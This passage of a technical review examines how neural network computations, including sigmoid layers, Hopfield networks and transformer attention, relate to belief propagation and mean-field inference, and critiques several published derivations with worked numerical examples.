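*Dynamic mean-field and cavity methods for diluted Ising systems* (2011) notes that expanding the exact distribution to first and second order in the interactions gives the same two equations. BP therefore agrees with the exact distribution to second order, even on a graph with cycles. Cycles affect the result only from third order, because the shortest cycle is a triangle and evidence must cross three links to go around it.

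For the two spins, the four calculations give these means:

| Calculation | Spin 1, J = 1 | Spin 2, J = 1 | Spin 1, J = 0.1 | Spin 2, J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP (exact here) | 0.762 | 0.580 | 0.7616 | 0.0759 |
| One feed-forward pass | 0.762 | 0.642 | 0.7616 | 0.0760 |
| Mean-field fixed point | 0.940 | 0.735 | 0.7648 | 0.0763 |
| TAP fixed point | 0.709 | 0.450 | 0.7616 | 0.0757 |

At J = 0.1 the reaction term removes almost all of the mean-field error at spin 1. At J = 1 it subtracts too much, and both means fall below their true values.

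The TAP equation describes a fixed point but not how to reach it. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) points out that the equation has no time indices. We can recover them by tracking the rounds in the BP expansion. The new mean of spin i depends on its neighbours' means from one round earlier, but the reaction term uses spin i's own mean from two rounds earlier, because its influence takes one round to reach the neighbours and another to return. If each layer of a network were one round, the reaction term would be a negative connection that skips a layer. An ordinary recurrent network has no such term.

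### When the reaction term is negligible

Whether the reaction term is negligible in a network with many weak connections depends on how quickly the couplings shrink as their number grows. Suppose a spin has 1,000 neighbours, each with a coupling of 0.001. Their combined influence can be as large as 1, but the squared couplings in the reaction term add up to only 0.001. If the couplings are instead about 0.032 in size and have random signs, the positive and negative influences largely cancel. The combined influence is again about 1 in size, but the squared couplings also add up to about 1.

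*Ising Models for Inferring Network Structure From Spike Data* (2011) notes that the reaction term is as large as the mean-field term in spin glasses, which are magnetic systems with random couplings that average near zero. The TAP equation is therefore the correct one for these systems. Neural networks usually start training with random weights of roughly the same size as these couplings, one over the square root of the number of inputs. The mean-field equation could therefore be wrong for a symmetric recurrent network even if each weight is tiny.

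Roudi and colleagues compared the approximations on activity from a simulated cortical network. They ran the equations in reverse, inferring the couplings of a pairwise model from the neurons' means and correlations, and checked the results against a slow but more accurate fitting method. Mean field did reasonably well only with 40 neurons and time bins of 2 milliseconds. TAP did very well with both 40 and 100 neurons at every bin width they tried.

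TAP becomes exact for a standard spin-glass model as the number of spins grows, but *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) warns that the right correction depends on the statistics of the couplings, and that the equation can have many solutions. *A Dynamical Mean-Field Theory for Learning in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020) derives a version for networks with two layers and no connections within a layer. For independent random weights, each layer computes tanh(h + Wm − c·m′), where m is the state of the other layer, m′ is the layer's own state and c is a constant set by the model. This differs from a standard layer only by a negative connection from each unit to itself.

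Trained weights are not independent random numbers. For structured couplings, *Ising distribution as a latent variable model* (2018) recommends a variant called adaptive TAP. This variant adds a second variable for each spin to track how much its input fluctuates, so a network implementing it would need more than one activation per unit.

### Hopfield networks as a limit of BP

The best-known derivation of a network from BP itself is by Ott and Stoop (2006), in *The Neurodynamics of Belief Propagation on Binary Markov Random Fields*. Their target is the continuous Hopfield network, a recurrent network with symmetric weights that settles from a starting state into a stable one. In their version, the activity x_i of each neuron follows

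dx_i/dt = − x_i + tanh( Σ_k w_ki·x_k ) + I_i

where I_i is an external signal. They start from the binary BP update and let the messages change continuously instead of in rounds. Each message moves towards the value that BP would assign it, so the fixed points are the same as before.

Next they write each message as a weight times an activity, u(i→j) = w_ij·x_i^j, with w_ij = tanh J_ij. At this stage neuron i still has a separate activity for each neighbour j. If the weights are small, the outer atanh has almost no effect. If each neuron has many inputs, they argue, the one input that BP excludes makes little difference, so they put it back. All the activities of neuron i then obey the same equation. If they also start out equal, they stay equal, and a single number x_i can replace them all. Finally, a weak external field can move from inside the tanh to outside it. (That step serves only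 to match the chosen form of the Hopfield equation.)

The derivation therefore needs weak weights and fields, many inputs for each neuron, and matching starting messages. But unlike loopy BP, symmetric Hopfield networks of this type are guaranteed to settle, because a function of their state decreases over time. For tanh units, this function has the same form as the mean-field free energy.

A BP fixed point can be stable in continuous time but unstable in ordinary BP, which updates in rounds. Ott and Stoop also claim that its stability is the same in both, but their condition rules out only deviations that grow steadily. In ordinary BP, a deviation can also grow while reversing its sign each round, and continuous time removes this kind of oscillation.

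They tested the approximation on a model with no external fields, in which every neuron has 20 neighbours and all the weights are equal and positive. The weight is tanh(1/T), so a higher temperature T means weaker coupling. At high temperatures, both methods give every spin a mean of zero. Below a critical temperature, which differs between the methods, the spins align. The critical temperature is T = 19.98 for the Hopfield network, where 20·tanh(1/T) = 1, and T = 18.98 for BP, where 19·tanh(1/T) = 1. The difference between 20 and 19 is due entirely to the exclusion rule. The two methods agree far from the critical points, and their results get closer as the number of neighbours increases.

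The gap is serious when each spin has few neighbours. In the earlier example of four coupled spins without fields, each spin has only three neighbours. At J = 0.45, BP correctly gives each spin a 0.5 probability of being +1, but a Hopfield network with weights tanh J settles on 0.86 or 0.14, depending on where it starts.

Ott and Stoop say that Hopfield networks "exactly implement" a continuous form of BP in the limit of many weak connections, but this depends on how quickly the weights shrink as the number of connections grows. Putting one excluded input back into each sum has a small effect at each neighbour, and these effects add up at the original neuron. As the spin-glass case shows, their total vanishes when the weights shrink like one over the number of connections, but not when random weights shrink like one over the square root of that number. Where the limit does hold, BP and mean-field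 inference give the same answer, so the network's behaviour would not be evidence for BP over mean-field inference.

### Exact matches and approximate ones

A recurrent network of tanh units with symmetric weights and no self-connections performs mean-field inference exactly, whatever the size of its weights. Its fixed points are the stationary points of the mean-field free energy for the pairwise model with the same couplings and fields. This correspondence only relabels the network unless the pairwise model with those weights also describes the data. If the weights are not symmetric, as in most trained recurrent networks, no such pairwise model exists.

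A feed-forward network has no returning signals to exclude. If its connections form a tree that carries evidence from the leaves to a single output, the evidence follows the same route as in BP, and each link adds only the small error of one feed-forward pass. But a standard layer connects every input to every unit, which creates many cycles in the graph.

The smallest case has one input spin, two hidden spins and one output spin, with each hidden spin connected to both the input and the output. With every coupling equal to 1 and a field of 1 on the input alone, the exact mean of the output is 0.661. The feed-forward network gives 0.858, largely because it counts the same evidence twice, once through each hidden unit.

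Designing a network around a graphical model doesn't necessarily lead to BP either. Barber, Clark and Anderson (2018), in *Neural Propagation of Beliefs*, build neural circuits from directed graphical models. Their circuits predict each variable from the product of its parents' current marginal distributions and use feedback and sideways connections to reconcile the predictions. As in mean-field inference, each variable has one distribution that all its neighbours use, instead of BP's separate message for each connection.

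Every match in this section also depends on a sigmoid, a softmax or a tanh, because these functions turn log-odds into probabilities or means. A rectifier can output any positive number, so its activation can't be the mean of a spin, and these derivations don't apply to it.

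## Proofs that rewrite any feed-forward network as a graphical model

Any sigmoid network can be turned into a graphical model with the same graph. Each unit becomes a binary variable, which is on with the probability that the unit would output if its inputs were the values of the variables below it. The result is a Bayesian network, a directed graphical model whose joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. But the neural network's forward pass (one run from input to output) does not compute the marginal probabilities of this model. As with the tanh units of the previous section, it averages over a parent's states before applying the nonlinear function, when it should average afterwards.

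For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.5 and feeds a second unit with weight 4 and no bias. In the forward pass, the second unit outputs σ(4 × 0.5) = σ(2) = 0.881, where σ is the sigmoid. In the Bayesian network, the first unit is on with probability 0.5. The second unit is on with probability σ(4) = 0.982 when the first is on and σ(0) = 0.5 when it is off, so its marginal probability is the average of the two, 0.741.

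Four proofs match any feed-forward network to a graphical model. One removes all uncertainty from the variables, another gives only an approximate match, another uses an infinite graph, and the last changes the update rule of belief propagation (BP).

### Variables without uncertainty

Eaton (2022), in *Belief propagation generalizes backpropagation*, converts any network of differentiable functions into a graphical model without changing what the network computes. Each function z = f(u, v) becomes a factor on u, v and z that is zero unless z equals f(u, v), a conversion Eaton calls lifting. Each input also gets a factor that fixes its value, and the output gets the factor e^z, which favours larger outputs. Because the variables are continuous, BP uses integrals instead of sums.

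Every message from the inputs towards the output is then a point mass, with all its probability on the value the network computes. Multiplying a point mass by any other positive message does not move it. Cycles in the graph are therefore harmless, because repeated evidence cannot make a certain value more certain. BP converges after one forward and one backward pass, and every belief is a point mass on the right value.

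Messages also travel back from the output. Eaton proves that the slope of such a message's logarithm, at the computed value of its variable, is the derivative of the output with respect to that variable. Backpropagation computes these same derivatives during training.

For z = u·v, with u = 3x and v = x², the forward pass at x = 2 gives u = 6, v = 4 and z = 24. The message back to u is e^(4u), because v is fixed at 4, and the message back to v is e^(6v), because u is fixed at 6. Written in terms of x, these messages are e^(12x) and e^(6x²), and their product is e^(12x + 6x²). The slope of its logarithm is 12 + 12x, which is 36 at x = 2. Differentiating z = 3x³ directly gives 9x², which is also 36 at x = 2. The match is guaranteed only at the x used in the forward pass. At x = 3, the same messages give a slope of 48, but the true derivative is 81.

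This proof covers far more than sigmoid units and recovers the network's values and gradients exactly, but the beliefs carry no uncertainty. If a unit outputs 0.7, its variable equals 0.7 with probability 1, which is different from a 70% belief that something is true. Lifting therefore can't show that a network's activations represent degrees of belief about the data.

Eaton leaves open what happens when the inputs are uncertain, but expects that neither the beliefs nor the derivatives would then be exact in general. In the same example, if x starts as a Gaussian centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplying it by the message e^(12x + 6x²) moves its centre to 2.41. Later forward messages would pass this shift on, and cycles would compound it.

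### The forward pass as approximate inference

*A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) keeps the variables uncertain and the graph finite. A chain graph is a graphical model that can have both directed and undirected edges. Each network layer becomes a layer of random variables, which are independent given the layers that feed into them. Each variable's distribution depends on a weighted sum of its parents plus a bias, with the same weights and biases as the network.

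A variable's exact marginal is the average of its conditional distribution over every joint state of its parents. Shen and Cremers avoid computing this average by assuming that the variable's expected value is approximately linear in its parents' values. The mean of a linear function depends only on the means of its inputs, so the approximation needs no sum over joint states and ignores correlations between the parents. The result is the ordinary layer equation φ(Wm + b), where m contains the parents' means.

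The type of variable determines the activation function φ. Variables with values 0 and 1 give the sigmoid, values −1 and +1 give tanh, and a choice among several labels gives softmax. Shen and Cremers extend this to the rectifier, which the derivations in the previous section could not cover. They use a Gaussian variable whose negative values are set to zero. Before this step, its mean is the unit's total input a and its standard deviation is |tanh a|. For inputs of 1 and −1, the resulting means are 1.03 and 0.03, close to the rectifier's outputs of 1 and 0.

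Linearity is a strong assumption. The error in the opening example is 0.14 with a weight of 4, but about 0.0005 with a weight of 0.4, where the forward pass gives 0.5498 and the exact marginal is 0.5493. Shen and Cremers call the approximation coarse and say it is accurate only when weights are small or the function is already close to linear. They suggest that its error might explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network, but they do not test this.

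Their framework covers convolutional networks, recurrent networks and residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, as transformers do. For one common type of residual block, the graph needs a second copy of a layer of variables, with copied weights. For an older type, it needs connections with weights fixed by hand, which they describe as somewhat artificial. In each case, they choose the graph to reproduce an existing network design.

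An interpretation with real random variables makes it possible to draw samples, which Eaton's does not. Shen and Cremers use this in a training method that, on each forward pass, draws random values for some units from their distributions and computes the others as usual. They compared it with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. In a 20-layer image classifier, sampling improved the results over a wide range of rates and worked best at 30% of units, whereas dropout helped only at 10%.

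On another task, a recurrent network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time in a scrambled order. Its accuracy was 90.5% without either method, 91.5% with sampling and 92.0% with dropout. With the pixels in their normal order, all three accuracies were between 98.3% and 98.4%. The graphical model therefore led to a usable method that performs about as well as dropout, which was developed without the graphical model.

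### An infinite tree on which the forward pass is exact

In *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023) keep the forward pass fixed and take two steps to build a different graph on which it is exact inference.

The first step turns the network into a tree. A hidden unit that feeds three units in the next layer becomes three variables, one for each connection. Each of these gets its own copy of everything below it, down to the inputs. The copies have the same weights, and copies of an input have the same observed value. But copies of a hidden variable can take different values, because each is a separate random variable.

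The second step makes L copies of every variable except the outputs, again with everything below them, and divides the weight on each copied connection by L. A child with one parent and weight w now has L parents, each with weight w/L, so its total input is w times the fraction of those parents that are on. As L grows, this fraction approaches p, the probability that any one copy is on. The input therefore approaches w·p, which is exactly what a network unit receives from a parent with activation p.

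Li and colleagues prove the result for an undirected version of the tree. Its factors equal e^(w/L) when a parent copy and its child are both on, and 1 otherwise. If each copy has log-odds s from its own inputs, summing over one copy multiplies the child's odds by (1 + e^(s + w/L)) / (1 + e^s). With L copies, the child's log-odds are

L · ln( (1 + e^(s + w/L)) / (1 + e^s) )

This expression approaches w·σ(s) as L grows. Contributions from several parents add, so the paper's first theorem follows. In the limit of large L, the probability that any variable is on, given the inputs, equals the corresponding unit's activation.

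For the opening example, s = 0 and w = 4. The limit can also be worked out for a directed version of the tree, in which the child's probability is the average of the sigmoid over all states of its parents:

| Copies of the parent (L) | Child's probability, undirected tree | Child's probability, directed tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.741 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.883 | 0.879 |
| Limit (the neural network) | 0.881 | 0.881 |

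The first row shows that the directed and undirected versions are not equivalent even when the graph is a tree, although Li and colleagues treat them as equivalent. In an undirected model, a link to an unobserved child changes the parent's probability, here from 0.5 to 0.965. In a directed model, it would stay at 0.5. This discrepancy disappears as L grows, so it does not affect the limit. With L = 100, the undirected link raises the probability of each copy of the parent only to 0.509.

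This disappearing effect explains why the forward pass can be exact without backward messages. Each copy has a tiny weight, and the squares of the L weights sum to only w²/L. The construction therefore produces the regime from the previous section, where the reaction term vanishes and BP agrees with mean-field inference. The exactness of the forward pass on this tree is thus no reason to describe the network as running BP rather than mean-field inference.

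The resulting graph is very large, even for a small network. One network in Li and colleagues' experiments has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. With L = 100, its tree has 400 variables for the second hidden layer, 160,000 for the first and 64 million for the inputs. Each additional layer of four units would multiply the largest number by 400. Li and colleagues offer the tree as a definition of what the network's hidden units mean and do not propose building it.

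### Matching gradients

The second theorem concerns training. In the limit, the gradient of the tree's log-likelihood with respect to each weight equals the gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss, which is the standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. (The two have opposite signs if one is maximised and the other minimised.)

The proof compares the tree before and after someone observes the correct output. The gradient for a connection depends on how much this observation changes the probability that the nodes at both ends are on. Each link along a path multiplies that change by about w·σ′/L, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, but it also multiplies the number of identical paths by L. The factors of L cancel, leaving the product of weights and slopes that backpropagation computes.

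The Bayesian network with the same shape as the neural network lacks this property. In the opening example, if the correct output is "on", raising the weight increases that output's log-probability at a rate of 0.060 in the neural network but only 0.012 in the Bayesian network. So if the small Bayesian network is the true meaning of the neural network, ordinary training uses the wrong gradient.

The infinite tree fixes this by removing shared hidden causes. Suppose one hidden variable is on half the time and feeds two outputs, each with weight 4 and bias −2. Each output is on with probability 0.881 when the hidden variable is on and 0.119 when it is off. In the Bayesian network, the outputs agree 79% of the time because both depend on the same variable. In the infinite tree, each output has its own copies of the hidden variable, so the outputs are independent and agree 50% of the time. Each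 output is on half the time in both models.

A hidden unit in the tree is thus an infinite set of independent variables, and its activation is the fraction of them that are on. This is a coherent probabilistic meaning, but it differs from a belief about a single fact, such as whether a text is in French, that many later predictions jointly depend on. Both theorems also hold for any weights, so they give the network's activations no more meaning after training than before.

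### Calibration experiments with a finite number of copies

Li and colleagues use the tree to derive a fine-tuning method for networks. When L is finite, the average of a unit's copies is roughly Gaussian, with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/L. They draw hidden activations from these distributions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose new samples, and adjust the weights after each draw. Unlike a forward pass, the sampler uses the correct output as well as the input.

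They first generated data from small Bayesian networks and Markov networks (undirected graphical models), for which they could calculate or estimate the true output probabilities. They trained neural networks on 800 examples, fine-tuned them for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated each experiment 100 times. After 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, the mean errors in the predicted probabilities, in percentage points, were:

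| Source of the data | Weight setting | No fine-tuning | L = 10 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.3 | 3.44 | 2.35 | 3.46 |
| Bayesian network | 1 | 4.26 | 3.31 | 4.26 |
| Bayesian network | 3 | 2.83 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| Bayesian network | 10 | 5.49 | 7.26 | 5.46 |
| Markov network | 0.3 | 3.81 | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Markov network | 1 | 2.78 | 1.99 | 2.77 |
| Markov network | 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

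Fine-tuning with L = 10 reduced the error when the weights that generated the data were small and usually increased it when they were large. It reduced the error in nine of fourteen cases, counting these seven experiments and the same seven with only 100 epochs of training.

They also tested the method on real forest cover data, where the true probabilities are unknown, by measuring the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Fine-tuning with L = 10 reduced this gap in three of four comparisons, in one of them from 10.9 to 6.9 percentage points, but increased it from 4.3 to 7.7 points in the fourth.

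On the artificial data, after 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, the results for L = 1,000 matched those of the ordinary network almost exactly, as the theory predicts for large L. The 20 more epochs of training therefore cannot alone explain the improvements in the table. There was an exception after only 100 epochs. For the Markov network with weight setting 3, the error fell from 0.87 to 0.60 points with L = 1,000 and to 0.57 with L = 10, so the extra training may explain most of that gain. The clear improvements in the table came at L = 10, where the sampler is furthest from the infinite tree. The tree therefore suggested a useful family of methods, but the useful ones are those for which the forward pass is no longer exact inference.

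### A transformer theorem with a different update

The remaining proof is the transformer theorem mentioned earlier, whose graph comes from the network's own attention and weights. It applies to transformers with sigmoid units in their feed-forward blocks. The graph has one variable for each token position, and the variable's belief is a number stored in the residual stream there. The attention weights define the edges. The feed-forward weights at each position define a factor, which combines two incoming beliefs m₀ and m₁ into a new one:

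new belief = σ( w₀ · logit(m₀) + w₁ · logit(m₁) + b )

Here logit(m) is the log-odds of m. According to the theorem, one forward pass through a layer is one round of "weighted" BP on this graph, for any choice of weights.

One might object that the theorem is trivial because the graph is defined by the computation it is supposed to explain. The paper argues that the theorem's content lies in how it identifies the parts, even though nobody designed transformers as BP: attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs, the residual stream holds them together, and the sigmoid combines them exactly as the factor requires. This doesn't answer the objection, because the update is not generally the sum-product update. It correctly multiplies two independent messages about one variable when w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, but for other weights it usually matches no factor at all.

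To see why, write r for the odds of an incoming belief, m/(1 − m). A pairwise factor with table entries f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁, where the first index is the neighbour's value, changes these odds to

(f₁₁ · r + f₀₁) / (f₁₀ · r + f₀₀)

The weighted update instead contributes r^w, multiplied by a constant. The two can agree for every r only if w is 1, 0 or −1. These are the cases in which the factor forces the variables to be equal, ignores the neighbour, or forces the variables to differ. (The bias can also add fixed evidence for one value.)

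For weights between −1 and 1, the update approximates BP when the evidence is weak. In the spin notation, the matching weight is w = tanh J. Suppose a factor makes two variables agree with probability 0.75, which corresponds to w = 0.5. If the neighbour's belief is 0.6, BP sends 0.550 and the weighted update gives 0.551. If the neighbour's belief is 0.99, the weighted update gives 0.909, but BP sends only 0.745 because its message through this factor can't exceed 0.75.

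Even the approximation fails for weights above 1, which ordinary training does not prevent. A pairwise factor cannot strengthen the evidence that passes through it, so a weight of 2 amounts to counting the same evidence twice.

The update also takes the log-odds of each belief before weighting it, whereas a feed-forward block multiplies its weights by the stored numbers directly. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 and weights of 1, the formula gives 0.727, but a sigmoid unit that receives those two numbers gives 0.769. The update's inputs are also whole beliefs rather than messages, which leads to the double counting described earlier.

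The author reports that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, has verified the theorem. Such a check can show that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that an update defined as BP is the sum-product algorithm.

### Hand-set weights and the uniqueness claim

A companion theorem gives explicit weights that are supposed to make a transformer run exact belief propagation on any declared factor graph. Each variable and factor becomes a token with eight numbers, including its belief, its index, a neighbour's index and four entries for a factor table. Two attention heads each fetch one neighbour's belief, and the feed-forward block combines the two beliefs with w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0.

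This update does not use the factor's four table entries. With incoming beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 0.727 whether the factor makes its variables agree or differ. The construction therefore shows that a transformer could fetch two beliefs and multiply their odds, which is one part of BP, but it omits the sum over a factor's other variables. According to a corollary, a transformer with these weights cannot hallucinate on a tree-structured knowledge base, but this depends on the update being exact BP.

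The uniqueness theorem is the converse result that a sigmoid transformer must have these same weights if it produces exact posteriors for every input. Within the three-number formula for the update, this follows because setting both beliefs to 0.5 makes both log-odds zero and forces b = 0. Varying one belief at a time then forces each weight to be 1.

But a general feed-forward block has many hidden units, and different weights can compute the same function. The simplest example is swapping two hidden units along with their connections. A network might also spread the calculation over several layers. So in general, exact outputs do not determine a transformer's internal steps.

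### What the transformer experiments measured

In the main experiment, a transformer with two layers and about 5,000 parameters learned to compute marginals from 20,000 randomly generated factor graphs, with 2,000 held out for testing. Each graph had two binary variables joined by one factor. On the test graphs, the mean error was 0.00075, so the outputs usually matched the exact probabilities to about three decimal places.

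The outputs agree closely, but the problem is easy. With only one factor and no other evidence, a marginal is the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four. If the entries for a variable being on are 0.6 and 0.8, and the other two are 0.2 and 0.4, the variable is on with probability 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. This calculation doesn't require passing evidence between factors or excluding anything from a message, so accurate outputs can't distinguish BP from direct summation.

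The author presents the result as confirmation that training finds BP weights, but the reported experiment compares only outputs. The trained network also used rectifiers, so neither the theorem about sigmoid transformers nor the uniqueness claim applies to it. The author concedes that the network's internal representations need not correspond to the quantities in the proof.

A separate set of 500 trials ran loopy BP without a transformer on graphs of three to six variables with one or two cycles. It converged every time, with average errors between 0.0004 and 0.0036 across the five types of graph. The factor entries were random numbers between 0.1 and 1, which typically give couplings of about 0.3 and never more than 1.15. In the triangles and squares, every variable has two neighbours, so Mooij and Kappen's condition guarantees convergence for any finite coupling. The trials give little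 information about larger graphs with many short cycles and strong couplings, where loopy BP is most likely to fail.

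## Derivations of attention as probabilistic inference

In Coppola's transformer theorem, the attention weights are the edges of a known graph. They can also be treated as probabilities over an unknown graph, where each weight is the probability that one position is connected to another. The output of an attention head is then exactly an expected value, whatever the network's weights are.

### Attention as an expected value

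Suppose a hidden variable J_i names the position that position i is connected to, with probability

P(J_i = j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

Here q_i is the query at position i, with the usual scaling constant absorbed into it, and k_j is the key at position j. The expectation of the value vector is Σ_j P(J_i = j) · v_j, which is the formula for the head's output.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the expected value is (0.755, 0.335), and an attention head with those scores outputs the same vector.

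*Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) had already described attention as inference about a categorical variable. It also replaced that single variable with chains and parse trees of variables that depend on one another. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the sentence "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling" to illustrate hidden relationships. The word "it" probably refers to the sample, but nothing in the text marks the connection.

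The identity does not prove that such a variable exists in the data. Any non-negative weights that sum to one form a probability distribution, so the identity is a relabelling that holds even for a network with random parameters. If a head gives "sample" an attention weight of 0.8 when processing "it", the number is a belief about what the pronoun refers to only if tokens given that weight are the correct referent about 80% of the time.

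The identity also leaves the joint distribution unspecified. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 of these variables at every position, and the identity doesn't specify how they relate to one another. Even for one head, the scores determine only the probabilities of the connections given the text. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 could come from three connections that had equal prior probabilities but fit the text to different degrees, or from three that fit equally well but had different prior probabilities.

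The expectation is exact for the head's output, but not for what later layers compute from it. Suppose the three values are the log-odds 4, −4 and −4 for some event. Attention takes their weighted average, 1.32, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.79. If exactly one connection is real, the correct probability is the weighted average of the three separate probabilities, 0.66. A feed-forward unit makes the same error when it averages over an uncertain input before applying its nonlinearity. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) therefore separates the probabilistic model of connections from ordinary "soft" attention, which it treats as one way of estimating that model.

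### Averaging over possible graphs

Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, supply a joint distribution for one head. They write x for the observed vectors and φ for a set of edges between them. The prediction for an unknown quantity y is then an average over all possible graphs:

E[y | x] = Σ_φ p(φ | x) · v(x, φ)

The posterior p(φ | x) is the softmax of ln p(x, φ) for any joint distribution. To obtain standard attention, the derivation assumes that each query connects to exactly one key and that all keys are equally likely beforehand. Each edge contributes a factor equal to the exponential of its attention score, and v applies the value matrix to the connected key's vector.

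If each query connects to exactly one key, three queries and three keys allow 27 graphs, compared with 512 if any set of edges were possible. The joint distribution has a separate factor for each query's edge, so the sum over the 27 graphs splits into three sums, each the denominator of an ordinary softmax.

This split requires every graph to have the same normalising constant Z. But if each graph defines its own distribution over x, Z generally depends on whether two queries share a key. For example, if every node is a scalar Gaussian variable and every edge has weight 0.5, Z is about 6% larger when two queries share a key. Singh and Buckley's equations use one Z for the data and the graph together. This makes the split exact, but the prior over graphs is then not quite uniform.

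### Iterative attention and Hopfield networks

Singh and Buckley extend the model to hidden nodes. They sum over the possible edges and adjust an estimate μ_i of each hidden node's value to reduce the variational free energy. The gradient of the free energy is an average over edges, weighted by a softmax. Each adjustment is therefore a round of attention, but the probabilistic model determines the value function, which a transformer would learn freely.

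If the observed nodes are stored patterns x_j, and each hidden node connects to one of them, the update is

new μ_i = Σ_j softmax_j(μ_i · x_j) · x_j

This is the update of a modern continuous Hopfield network, an associative memory different from the tanh network that Ott and Stoop studied. Suppose the stored patterns are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the starting estimate is (1, 0.5). The scores are 2 and 1, so the first update gives (1.46, 0.54). Two more updates give (1.90, 0.10), and the estimate settles near (1.96, 0.04), close to the first pattern. Under mild conditions on the factors, no update raises the free energy.

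Slot attention, a method for separating an image into objects, follows from assuming instead that each observed node connects to one hidden "slot". The softmax then runs over slots, so raising the probability that one slot accounts for a part of the image lowers the probability that the others do.

The probabilistic model also led to new kinds of attention. Singh and Buckley tested one in which the value function includes both a neighbour and that neighbour's neighbour. On an artificial task that required information from two linked positions, one layer of this attention performed nearly as well as two layers of ordinary attention, while one ordinary layer could not learn the task. Another version uses a prior that favours nearby positions and widens its window only when needed. It reduced computation on a toy problem when the relevant position was usually close or the vectors were long.

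Singh and Buckley interpret only the attention computation of a single head. They speculate that transformers with residual connections may approximate iterative inference, but they do not test this.

### The Probabilistic Transformer

A model of a whole network needs a joint distribution that covers every round of attention. *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts from such a distribution and derives a network from it. The model is a conditional random field, an undirected graphical model of hidden variables given an observed input, here a sentence.

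Each word i has a hidden label Z_i, which can take one of d values, and a variable H_i for its dependency head, the word it grammatically depends on. The model has several channels, like the attention heads of a transformer. Each channel has its own H_i, but all channels share the same labels. Although the variables come from grammar, the model does not require the dependencies to form a tree.

The model has two kinds of factor. A unary factor, exp(S(w_i, Z_i)), scores how well the label Z_i fits the word w_i. A ternary factor joins H_i, Z_i and Z_j. It equals exp(T(Z_i, Z_j)) when H_i = j and 1 otherwise, so the labels of two words affect each other only if one word is the head of the other.

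Inference uses mean-field updates. Write Q_i(a) for the current probability that word i has label a, and R_i(j) for the current probability that its head is word j. For one channel, each iteration first updates the heads and then the labels:

R_i(j) ∝ exp( Σ_{a,b} Q_i(a) · Q_j(b) · T(a, b) )

Q_i(a) ∝ exp( S(w_i, a) + Σ_{j≠i} Σ_b Q_j(b) · [ R_i(j) · T(a, b) + R_j(i) · T(b, a) ] )

With several channels, the second update sums the contributions from all of them. The first term in square brackets comes from the possible heads of word i, and the second comes from words that may have word i as their head.

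As an example, each word in "dogs chase cats" can be labeled noun or verb, although the labels in the real model have no preset meaning. T is 2 for a noun whose head is a verb and 0 otherwise. The initial noun probabilities are 0.9 for "dogs", 0.2 for "chase" and 0.9 for "cats". As the head of "dogs", "chase" scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 and "cats" scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22.

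In the label update, the possible heads of "dogs" add 1.29 to its log-odds of being a noun. The words that may depend on "dogs" subtract 0.60, because this table gives higher scores to heads that are verbs. The log-odds rise from 2.20 to 2.89, and the probability that "dogs" is a noun rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Without the subtraction, the probability would be 0.97.

Factoring the table T into two smaller matrices, T = U·Vᵀ, shows the resemblance to attention. The score between words i and j becomes the dot product of Q_i·U and Q_j·V, which act as the query and the key. The softmax over j gives the attention weights. The first term of the label update then averages the vectors Q_j·V using those weights and multiplies the result by Uᵀ.

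### The symmetry assumption

In standard attention, a position receives information from the positions it attends to but not from those that attend to it, so the second term in the label update has no counterpart. This mismatch does not arise in Singh and Buckley's Hopfield case, because the stored patterns are fixed and don't have to be updated. In the Probabilistic Transformer, however, both ends of an edge are uncertain, so messages have to pass in both directions.

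Wu and Tu remove the difference by assuming that T is symmetric, so the score does not depend on which word is the head. They conclude that the attention weights are also symmetric, which makes the two terms equal and merges them into one with a factor of 2. But symmetric scores don't guarantee symmetric weights, because softmax normalizes each word's scores separately. Suppose three words have symmetric scores of 2 for words 1 and 2, 1 for words 1 and 3, and 0 for words 2 and 3. Softmax over word 1's scores of 2 and 1 gives word 2 a probability of 0.731, while softmax over word 2's scores of 2 and 0 gives word 1 a probability of 0.881. So even with a symmetric T, the simplified update is generally not the model's mean-field update.

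How symmetric a transformer's scores are depends on how it is trained. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of the matrix that combines the query and key weights. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, were more symmetric than decoder-only models such as GPT and Mistral, which predict the next token. The difference held across several model families and for images and audio.

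Their explanation is that when a model uses text on both sides of a word, each word in a pair helps predict the other during training, which makes the weight updates approximately symmetric. The symmetry assumption is therefore more plausible for encoders than for current chat models, although encoders' higher symmetry scores do not mean that their weights are exactly symmetric.

### Other differences from a standard transformer

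The two networks also differ in most of their other parts:

| Standard transformer | Probabilistic Transformer |
|---|---|
| Each position holds an unrestricted vector | Each position holds a probability distribution over labels |
| A position can attend to itself | A word cannot be its own head |
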